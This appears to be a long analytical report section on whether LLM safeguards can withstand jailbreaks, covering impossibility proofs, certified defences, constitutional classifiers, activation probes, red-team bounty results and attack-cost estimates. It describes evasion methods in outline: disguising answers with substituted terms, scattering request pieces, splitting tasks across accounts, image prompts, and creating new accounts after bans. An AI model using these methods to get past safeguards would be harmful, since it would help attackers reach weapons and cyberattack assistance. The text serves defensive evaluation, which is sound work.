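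Many particular programs are still easy to verify. If a program contains no instruction for opening the safe, and cannot acquire one, it will not open the safe. The Linux operating system runs certain small programs in its core only if a checker can prove them safe. The checker rejects some safe programs because it cannot prove that they are safe. Rice's theorem allows this, since it rules out only a checker that is right about every program.

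*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) applies this reasoning to language models. It proves that, for a model that could produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden answer and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide which answers are forbidden. A rule against certain fixed phrasings meets this condition, but no algorithm can decide which programs would do harm when run, so any filter that blocks all such programs must also block infinitely many permitted answers.

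Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error, so a filter's infinitely many errors could all be on texts that nobody ever writes. The theorem also does not apply when answers have a maximum length, because a finite list of forbidden answers could then, in principle, settle every case. A monitor that can stop each action a program takes can enforce some rules exactly, even when no filter could judge the program in advance. For rules about meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "never" with a tolerated error rate for a stated use and adversary, which is close to an upper bound on risk.

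A time limit also makes the problem solvable, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must sometimes run for nearly the whole limit. The proof uses a program that runs the checker to get its verdict and then does the opposite. The result resembles Ball and colleagues', since in both cases a checker with much less time than the system it checks will fail on some inputs.

Pérez-Acle then measured how often the difficulty arises, using 2.2 million random short programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch every program known to be unsafe. Checkers that stopped short of the full time limit would have looked almost perfect on a random sample, but each was wrong every time on programs written to defeat it.

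Other theoretical work concerns the model itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no general procedure can verify whether an artificial general intelligence is aligned. The theorem is again about a procedure that works for all such systems, while a developer needs to verify only one and may design it to be easier to verify.

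*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that one set of parameters cannot exactly match one target on a region of harmful inputs and a different target on a region of benign ones. The proof treats the model as a very smooth mathematical function, and two such functions that agree on one region must agree everywhere connected to it. The theorem does not rule out a model that comes extremely close to both targets, which might be safe enough.

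### Guarantees against limited attacks

Some researchers have pursued the opposite kind of proof, called certified robustness, which guarantees that no attack within a defined set can succeed. The idea comes from image recognition, where a system can add random noise to many copies of a picture, classify each one, and take a vote. If a large enough majority agrees, no change to the picture below a certain size can alter the result. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that this method does not carry over directly to text, because words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can.

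Erase-and-Check offers one of the clearest guarantees for text, against attacks that add a string, often gibberish, to the end of a harmful request. The defence removes the last word or word fragment, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and a filter checks each shortened version. If the added string is within the limit, one version will be the original request. The system therefore catches these attacks at least as reliably as its filter catches plain harmful requests, which was 92 or 99 per cent of the time for the two filters tested. This holds for every added string up to the limit, including those nobody has tried. But if someone asks for the same harmful information as a scene in a novel, deleting the ending will not recover the plain request, so the guarantee does not apply.

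SmoothLLM, another defence, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the model's answers. Its original guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds in practice, because attack success rates fall gradually, and derives a weaker guarantee that allows for some surviving attacks. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a theoretical analysis of this type of defence and reports that its own version is effective against adaptive attacks.

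Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested attacks that fall outside these assumptions. They collected 100 fluent jailbreaks from public sources, including role play and hypothetical scenarios, and ran them on six open-weight models. Four models refused all of them without any added defence. The table gives attack success rates for the other two and the average for all six. Semantic Smoothing rewrites the prompt in several ways, Self-Denoised Smoothing hides some of the words and has the model fill them in, and the perplexity filter looks for statistically unusual text. None of these three defences comes with a guarantee against jailbreaks.

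| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

Pratap and colleagues conclude that some defences made models less safe, but the last row gives reason for caution. The perplexity filter never flagged a prompt, so it cannot have protected anything, yet the success rate on Phi-4 was 13 points lower with it than without it. Differences of that size can evidently arise for other reasons, such as variation between runs, so the 14-point rise with SmoothLLM may not be an effect of the defence either.

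The evidence that the guarantees did not apply is stronger. In 1,800 tests of Erase-and-Check, deleting text never changed the filter's verdict, as one would expect if the harmful meaning ran through the whole prompt. The theorem remains true, but it does not cover this kind of attack. The attackers did not even adapt to the defences.

A proof that a safeguard withstands rewording would have to cover every prompt with the same meaning as a given request, and nobody has found a workable way to define that set. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by using a classifier's internal signals, where prompts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. They recorded the signals that 10,000 toxic texts produced, drew boxes around them, and calculated whether the classifier would flag every point inside. The last stage of such a classifier is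 mathematically simple enough that checking the worst point in a box settles the question for the whole box.

All three classifiers the researchers trained for the study failed certification, because every arrangement of boxes contained points that the classifier would have called harmless. The researchers cannot turn a point back into text, so they do not know whether any actual prompt would produce one of these points. Some boxes also enclosed the signals of harmless texts, which a good classifier should let through. Even a successful certificate would have covered only prompts whose signals fell inside the boxes, and the signals of a rephrased request might fall outside them.

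## Can a safeguard judge the meaning instead of the words?

The impossibility proofs do not rule out safeguards that check a prompt and its answer together, or that use the model's internal signals, and developers have built both. These safeguards are the most direct reply to the critics because step 3 would be false if they responded, as intended, to what a request means or what the answer contains.

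The bakery's customer can disguise a request for a recipe in any words, for example by asking how many "wheels" the bicycle needs instead of how many eggs the cake needs. But the customer still needs to get quantities, a method and an oven temperature, and a check on the answer can look for those without anticipating the talk of bicycles. If the assistant gives the right number of eggs, its internal calculations must have connected "wheels" with eggs. A monitor with access to those calculations might find the connection even if nobody has mentioned baking.

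Both ideas are plausible, but they only describe what a safeguard could use. Whether a real safeguard does depends on how developers train it and how well it holds up against people trying to get past it.

### Classifiers trained from a written list

The simplest way to check a text's meaning is to ask a second language model whether the text is harmful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes this as easy to set up but slow and expensive at scale. A model trained only to classify is usually faster and cheaper, but it needs many labelled examples.

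Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had language models write the training examples. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote questions and answers for every category. The researchers had these translated, paraphrased and combined with known jailbreak techniques, and trained two classifiers on the results.

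One classifier checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. This classifier cannot see the prompt, so it would not detect that "bicycle" meant "cake" in a coded answer. The researchers therefore also trained the first classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code.

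The rewriting was meant to teach the classifiers to ignore wording, and there is good evidence that it partly worked. Sharma and colleagues tested a later version of the system on jailbreak attempts that included techniques and rewritings absent from the training data. The model refused 14 per cent of the attempts on its own and more than 95 per cent with the classifiers. Training on more kinds of rewriting generally improved the results. But the attacks were written in advance, so attackers could not adjust them to the system's responses.

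### What the attackers found

Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack an early version, and estimate that 183 took an active part. Participants had to find one technique that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's, and the top reward was $15,000. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six.

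One of the participants' two most successful strategies was to reword a harmful question into a vaguer, innocent-looking one, which the system then answered. The other was to ask for very long answers, which earned points from the automated grader simply by being long. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unprotected model's. If so, the rewording removed some of what made the questions dangerous, and these attacks are weak evidence for step 3, which concerns phrasings that keep the meaning.

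The early version achieved this while refusing about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. A safeguard that refuses this much can stop many attacks without judging meaning well. The later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. However, the researchers tested it with automated attacks and did not repeat the human exercise.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge held soon afterward, in which 339 people got past another set of classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them got past the classifiers on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. Universal jailbreaks therefore existed for classifiers of this type, although Anthropic did not deploy the ones used in the challenge.

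### Disguised answers

Critics can reply that an attacker can rephrase the answer as well as the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this worked on the 2025 design. Some attackers had the model replace sensitive terms in its answer with harmless ones, much as the bakery's customer did. The classifier that checked answers did not flag them because it did not receive the prompt that explained the substitutions. Other attackers scattered pieces of a request through a long, harmless text and told the model to put them together.

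The researchers replaced the old pair of classifiers with a single one that checks the answer alongside the whole conversation. A substitution is easier to recognise when the classifier can see its definition, and scattered pieces often become recognisable once the model starts to assemble them. The single classifier needed 50 per cent more computing power than the pair. To reduce this, the researchers had a small classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The final version does the first screening by reading the model's internal signals.

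People attacked all four systems for rewards. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, which Cunningham and colleagues define as attacks that got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Running cost, 2025 design = 100 | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
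| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Internal signals, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost and the low refusal rates are clear. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the final system refused one query in 2,000. Its lead in robustness is much less certain. Even if it were no better than the 2025 design, there would be about a 12 per cent chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 independent queries. The real uncertainty is larger because the queries were not independent and the researchers changed some questions and reward rules partway through.

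Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. This result is less persuasive because the same kind of exercise has missed universal jailbreaks before. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the third system in the table, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In Kaur's terms, the programme failed an accidental positive control.

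However, disguising an answer makes it less likely to be correct. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks to a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2 per cent right, but only 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under the other. With four options per question, guessing would give 25 per cent. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may get much worse answers, and may not have the expertise to notice the mistakes.

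Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes a trial of this effect. Twenty-four people with scientific training but no background in biology spent two or three days on a difficult biological planning task. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak to it. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better. The groups were small, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade answers as much.

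The gap between 32.3 and 49 per cent is a reason to take that warning seriously. Some disguises handicap the attacker less than others, and people will look for those. More capable models may also lose less of their ability when they work with encoded text, as GPT-4 handled encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not. But a more capable classifier should also be better at recognising what an encoded request means.

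### Reading the model's internal signals

The first stage of the final system is a probe, a very simple classifier that works on a model's internal signals. At each token, the model's calculations produce a long list of numbers, a. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w·a + b)

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant, both learned from examples, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has to calculate a anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe adds about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

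Training a probe to work during an answer is harder than it looks from the formula. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer and a harmless one may open with the same sentence. If the probe had to match the label at every token, it would learn to flag harmless openings. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the places where the probe's harm scores were highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one alarming word would not trigger it.

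The researchers tested their best probe on about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers whose work had not been used in training. About 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a separate classifier that needs much more computation, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. The probe's scores also agreed less closely with the classifier's than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other, which suggests that the probe detects something that classifiers of the text miss.

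The probe may be responding to particular words or to the length of a prompt rather than to the request's meaning, since a weighted sum can respond to any of these. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) proposes tests to tell them apart, such as checking whether a probe reacts to how often certain tokens appear. It is encouraging that Klerings and colleagues' probe stayed accurate across grammatical forms, but changing a request's grammar disguises it only mildly.

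Probes also have practical limits. Developers generally have to retrain a probe for each new version of a model, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, and probes may not recognise examples more complex than those in their training. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) lists transfer to other deployed systems as an open question. A language model labelled the paper's training data, so any errors in those labels could carry over to the probe. Attackers can also influence internal signals, as the adaptive attacks on Circuit Breakers showed.

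### Outside tests of a layered system

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, combines refusal training, a probe, a trained classifier and later analysis of usage. When the classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports a test in which the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to exploit known flaws in browser software. The safeguards can therefore recognise undisguised work of this kind, though they took 27 turns on average to do so.

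Results from outside testers were more mixed. Anthropic reported at the launch that testers in an external reward programme had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent the model single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

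The institute's result deserves more weight than the 30 public techniques. Anthropic had access to those techniques when it trained the classifiers, whereas the institute's testers could study how the system responded. Their result shows that a short, skilled attack can make progress, but Anthropic does not describe how far the testers got, so it is unclear whether a longer attack would succeed.

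The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, also tested the safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic has an obvious interest in quoting the favorable parts of outside tests, but FAR.AI's and 0DIN's results for recent Claude models are broadly consistent with its account.

### The safety margin

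Anthropic deliberately sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, rather than relying on them to separate harmful requests from harmless ones exactly. It calls these extra refusals a safety margin. The bakery could do the same by having its assistant refuse all questions about plums. A customer who tricked the assistant into discussing when plums are ripe would then have got past the safeguard without getting any closer to the recipe.

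Suppose a classifier scores requests for danger from 0 to 100. Plainly worded harmful requests score at least 80, and rewording can lower a score by up to 25 points. If the classifier blocks requests that score 75 or more, a reworded harmful request may score 55 and get through. A threshold of 50 would still catch it. Rewording can also lower a mildly sensitive question from 60 to 35, which gets it through, but the answer will be of little use for an attack.

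This is a good but partial reply to step 3. The classifier no longer has to treat every phrasing alike, provided no phrasing moves a harmful request all the way across the margin. The wider margin would not help if an attacker found a rewording that lowered the score by 60 points. Testers can measure how far known rewordings move the score, but the largest possible drop is another quantity they can only sample.

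Anthropic accordingly sorts jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor one gets an answer within the margin, a narrow harmful one gets some specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one opens up a whole class of dangerous behaviour. At the end of June, Anthropic judged that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was minor, including the one behind that month's dispute with the US government. A developer classifying its own product's failures has a reason to prefer the mildest category, but the distinction is sound, because a count that mixes the three kinds could rise while the danger fell.

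### What the margin cost ordinary users

At launch, the classifiers sent fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions to the older model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary on the release, reports hardly running into them. But the rate varied widely by subject. Anthropic had blocked almost all biology, so a patient asking about a blood test or a student revising for an exam could lose access to the better model. These refusals are much broader than the one query in 2,000 that Cunningham and colleagues reported for weapons classifiers, even allowing for the difference between counting sessions and queries.

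Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the block in August. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, took advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology questions went to a less capable model about 85 per cent less often. Most everyday health and educational questions now get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design generally do not, so Fable 5 is still of little use to professional biologists.

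The 85 per cent figure suggests that much of the original margin was avoidable, because a better description of what to allow removed most of the refusals. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally block harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no figures for its resistance to jailbreaks. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier became more accurate or less protective.

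In cybersecurity, Anthropic trained a new classifier after the June dispute. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also flags more harmless programming requests. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5, a later model with the same probe and classifier design, interrupts users less often than Fable 5 in this field.

### Tasks in harmless-looking pieces

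A mosaic, such as the recipe pieced together from separate baking questions, is harder to assemble in practice if the safeguard can see more of the user's activity.

Defences have improved within a single conversation. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier assesses the whole exchange, so a question about sinking plums can look different after one about spices. The checks on Opus 5 also cover files, search results and anything stored in the model's memory, where a user might otherwise leave parts of a request. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that users can split a task between accounts, and a classifier that checks each conversation separately cannot connect the parts.

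Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report considers an attacker who learns what they need by asking about seemingly harmless subjects. It judges this unlikely because the classifiers are designed to block such attempts, but the report's figures give only limited evidence that they do. The classifiers blocked every question from an internal trial about planning an attack, but only 64.6 per cent of questions in one public test of hazardous knowledge and 72.3 per cent in a test of practical virology. Anthropic did not aim to block all of the public questions, because they leave out the most dangerous material. The unblocked questions still show how much related knowledge remains available in pieces.

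The large red-teaming exercises provide little evidence about attacks that split a task into smaller requests, because they scored answers to set questions, which someone who splits a task well never asks. Splitting a task well takes knowledge, so it is harder for beginners than for experts. That protection may be weakening, since some participants in Sharma and colleagues' exercise already used other language models to help design their attacks.

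For Fable 5, Anthropic now keeps business customers' data for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. The stored data may reveal a pattern that no single answer contains, but only after Claude has responded. It also cannot connect a user's questions to Claude with the same person's questions to another company's model.

### When attack and defence use the same words

A security engineer who asks for the flaws in a program may intend to repair them or exploit them, and the request can be word for word the same in both cases. Even a safeguard that understood the request perfectly could not tell from it whether the engineer was an attacker. This differs from the problem in step 3, where the safeguard treats two phrasings differently although they mean the same thing.

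Anthropic divides cybersecurity work into four classes for Fable 5. The classifiers are supposed to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as testing a network by breaking into it. They allow some low-risk dual uses and block many others as part of a safety margin. Benign uses, such as fixing known flaws, should get through. Whether high-risk dual-use work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and whether they have permission, and Anthropic expects to block it for everybody until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

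One of the rules depends on facts outside the conversation. Fable 5 may find software flaws only if other widely available models can find them too. The same request about the same program could therefore be forbidden in June and allowed in December, after a competitor releases a better model.

Legitimate and dangerous work also overlap in biology. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers exploit this overlap by presenting dangerous work as ordinary research. A classifier that recognises the subject still can't check the stated purpose. The developer must therefore either refuse honest researchers too or find out who they are, and Anthropic does some of both. It offers approved organisations the model behind Fable 5 under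 the name Mythos, with some safeguards removed.

### Where does step 3 still hold?

The case for safeguards that judge meaning is strongest for detailed instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These instructions differ enough from ordinary conversation that a classifier can block most of them while refusing very few harmless queries. Classifiers also stopped most attacks of kinds that were missing from their training, so tests on some phrasings provide evidence about others. Attackers who succeeded mostly had to disguise the answer or make the question vaguer, and either could make the answer much less useful. But skilled people found universal jailbreaks for several versions of these classifiers, and nobody has shown that any classifier's decisions depend on meaning alone.

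In cybersecurity and advanced biology, classifiers recognise the subject well, and the margin absorbs many small failures. This weakens step 3 when someone merely rewords a plainly harmful request, but much less when they claim a legitimate purpose or split the work into parts that are each acceptable.

A safeguard that works in one field also won't automatically work in another. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* notes that a probe for biological weapons would need its own training data, policies and tests. Grok 4.5's uneven results in biology and explosives are further evidence of this. Where a developer has built no such safeguard, or where users can download a model and run it without the classifiers, refusal training is the only protection left, and the findings from the experiments on grammar and synonyms apply in full.

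## Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

Some defenders accept that some phrasing will always get past a model's safeguards, but reply that security has never meant a guarantee. Testing laboratories rate safes by how long they resist an expert with a given set of tools, often 15 or 30 minutes, which may be long enough for a guard to arrive. Cryptographers rate ciphers by the work it takes to break them. A computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need more than five trillion years on average to find a 128-bit key.

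On this view, the bakery doesn't need to stop every trick for getting the plum cake recipe. If the recipe is worth $500 to a rival and finding a phrasing that works costs $5,000, the rival would do better to buy a cake and try to work out the recipe from it.

Under this reply, red teams have to estimate how much effort an attack takes instead of setting an upper bound on the failure rate over all phrasings. But a red team that finds a jailbreak in six hours has proved only that people with its skills need at most about six hours. The developer wants to know the minimum time attackers need, and somebody else may know a quicker way. Cipher ratings have the same problem, since they assume that nobody has a better attack than the best one known. However, cryptographers can spend decades attacking one fixed design, while AI developers replace their models every few months.

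*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team works without expecting a guarantee. By October 2024 the team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. The last of the paper's eight lessons is that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". Another is that simple attacks often work as well as those that require heavy computation and full access to the model, and sometimes better. For example, the team found that one model usually refused illegal requests when they were typed but often complied when the same words appeared in an image.

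Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a study of 100 web pages that may have been built to fool a detector of phishing sites. The attackers had relied on simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. Microsoft's team therefore recommends testing simple techniques first, because real attackers are more likely to try them. This supports the case for making attacks harder, up to a point. Blocking simple attacks should stop many attackers who would otherwise succeed, even if more difficult attacks still work. But attackers may use simple methods only because they still work, and some may try harder once those methods fail.

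### What does a universal jailbreak cost?

The *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost of attacks in dollars. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI ran its 1,000 random and 500 expert combinations of jailbreak techniques on the leading models of four companies. All the attacks were static, meaning they did not adapt to the model.

Running every combination on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so FAR.AI screened the combinations in stages. In each domain, a combination first had to succeed on at least half of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 others. FAR.AI then tested those that passed on all 72 of the domain's requests and applied its 75 per cent threshold.

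| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, so the low attack costs for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from the other domains. On those two models, the expert did best in the same domains as random search. FAR.AI concludes that expertise mostly improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already found.

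The dollar figures cover what the attacker pays to query the model, and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They also depend on how the cost is calculated. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for hacking on Grok 4.5 at $24, which appears to be the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report also estimates the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but has to confirm that it is reliable. That method gives less credit for jailbreaks that nearly duplicate each other, and puts the cost at $206.

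Neither figure would deter many attackers. The models keep the same order under every setting FAR.AI tried, so the ranking is much better established than the prices.

### Where the $14,000 comes from

When a search finds no universal jailbreak, a simple average would mean dividing by zero. FAR.AI instead calculates a floor, starting from an estimate of roughly this form:

cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried before one works

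On Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal, so an attacker would have to try about 16 on average. None were universal on Claude Fable 5, but by the rule of three, that result is still consistent with a true rate of up to 3 in 1,000, at which an attacker would need about 333 tries on average. From that rate, FAR.AI concludes with 95 per cent confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

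That wording is too strong, because 333 candidates is an average. At a rate of 3 in 1,000, one attacker in ten would succeed within the first 35 candidates, at about a tenth of the average cost.

The floor may also be too high for an attacker who limits spending. FAR.AI's model attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and runs the full 103 queries only on those that look promising. This screening cuts the typical cost for Grok 4.5 from $925 to $164. It should help even more on a model where almost every candidate fails, yet the published floor is $14,200 with or without screening. The floor is also the same for every model, although their prices differ. It therefore seems to be based on running the full 103 queries for every candidate. If so, an attacker who dropped each bad candidate after eight queries would pay closer to $1,100.

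The largest gap is adaptive attacks. FAR.AI left them out because each one requires its own search against the live model, which would have cost too much across so many combinations and requests. FAR.AI acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The floor for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore doesn't account for the attacks a serious attacker would be most likely to use on them.

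FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5, an earlier model. But according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed only six hours to develop one for cyberattacks. It worked on every malicious request in OpenAI's test, including tasks with many steps. Even at $500 an hour, that much expert time would cost $3,000. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

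### Hours of expert time

AISI prefers to measure the difficulty of an attack in working hours. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on the older system, while an expert working on the newer one needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new technique. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

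Each of these times comes from a single search, and search times depend heavily on luck. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, a seven-hour search is consistent with an average of about 2 to 280 hours. Even so, two equally well-defended systems would produce a fortyfold gap only about one time in 20. The newer system was therefore probably harder to break, but the seven-hour figure is too uncertain to plan around.

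Attacks also take longer on some subjects than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, AISI's Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. It found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack.

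Every system that AISI had tested by then had a universal jailbreak. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety report, AISI also found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before its launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it received, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar attacks. A few weeks later, FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with static attacks and found no universal jailbreaks. Both results can be correct because AISI and FAR.AI used different methods.

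### Fifty attempts at 1.4 per cent

Some attackers may keep trying. The red-teaming company Gray Swan publishes how often jailbreak attempts succeed against particular models. In the December 2026 edition of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an attempt to get help from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a 1.4 per cent chance of working for chemical weapons and a 2.9 per cent chance for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the chances are higher, at 5.7 and 6.2 per cent.

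If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.014 and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.986^50, or about 51 per cent. A safeguard that stops almost 99 attempts in 100 would therefore fail against about half of the people willing to try 50 times. The table applies the same formula to other models. The first and last rows show the hardest and easiest to break of the 24 models in a public contest that Gray Swan held in November. The contest and the chemical weapons test used different attacks, so their rates are not directly comparable.

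| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, contest | 0.3% | 3% | 14% | 45% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical weapons | 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 94% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical weapons | 5.7% | 44% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, contest | 11.4% | 70% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* ("First AI agent safety ranking released"), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports a December 2026 test in which the evaluation company Arena ran 735 dangerous requests, taken from real conversations, five times each on 15 open-weight models. The most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, carried out the request in 44.2 per cent of runs, and carried out 68.3 per cent of the requests at least once in five runs. If the runs had been independent and every request equally likely to work, the second figure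 would have been about 95 per cent. The model refused some requests almost every time, so repeating those gained little.

Attackers also differ in skill. Gray Swan's contest figures for 26 models cover 4,508 people and 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8 per cent broke a safeguard. The average was more than 1,200 messages per person. If every message had the same independent chance of success, almost anyone who sent that many would have succeeded, but only 1,179 people did. Many of the others may have given up early, but the successes probably came largely from people who had found something that worked and used it again. The 51 per cent is likely to be too high for an unskilled person repeating one request, and it may be too low for a skilled person who learns from each refusal.

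An attacker planning something complicated also needs more than one answer. If 1.4 per cent of attempts succeed, each answer takes about 71 attempts on average, so 20 answers would take more than 1,400. A universal jailbreak removes most of that work, which is why FAR.AI and AISI count universal jailbreaks rather than single successful answers.

### Bans and monitoring

The calculation changes if the developer limits the number of attempts. Suppose the safeguards flag every failed attempt and the developer closes an account after ten flags. The attacker now gets ten attempts, and the chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra falls from 51 per cent to 13 per cent. The rule would rarely affect honest customers. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier refused one ordinary query in 2,000, and at that rate a customer would reach ten flags after about 20,000 queries.

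The attacker can open more accounts. Five accounts allow 50 attempts and bring the chance back to 51 per cent, so the ban's effect depends on how hard it is to get five accounts. If an account requires only an email address, this takes almost no effort. If it requires an identity check, the attacker needs five convincing identities and risks arrest each time. A developer may also link the accounts through shared payment details or similar prompts and close them all at once.

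Monitoring works best against attacks that need many queries, including automated adaptive attacks, because a long search leaves a long record. It is much less effective against someone who already has a working jailbreak and needs only a few messages. Banned attackers also keep what they have learned. If the tenth refusal reveals which wording nearly worked, they can start from that wording with a new account. AISI's experts worked with the companies' agreement, so they presumably didn't risk losing their accounts, and their times may understate how long a criminal who has to stay hidden would need.

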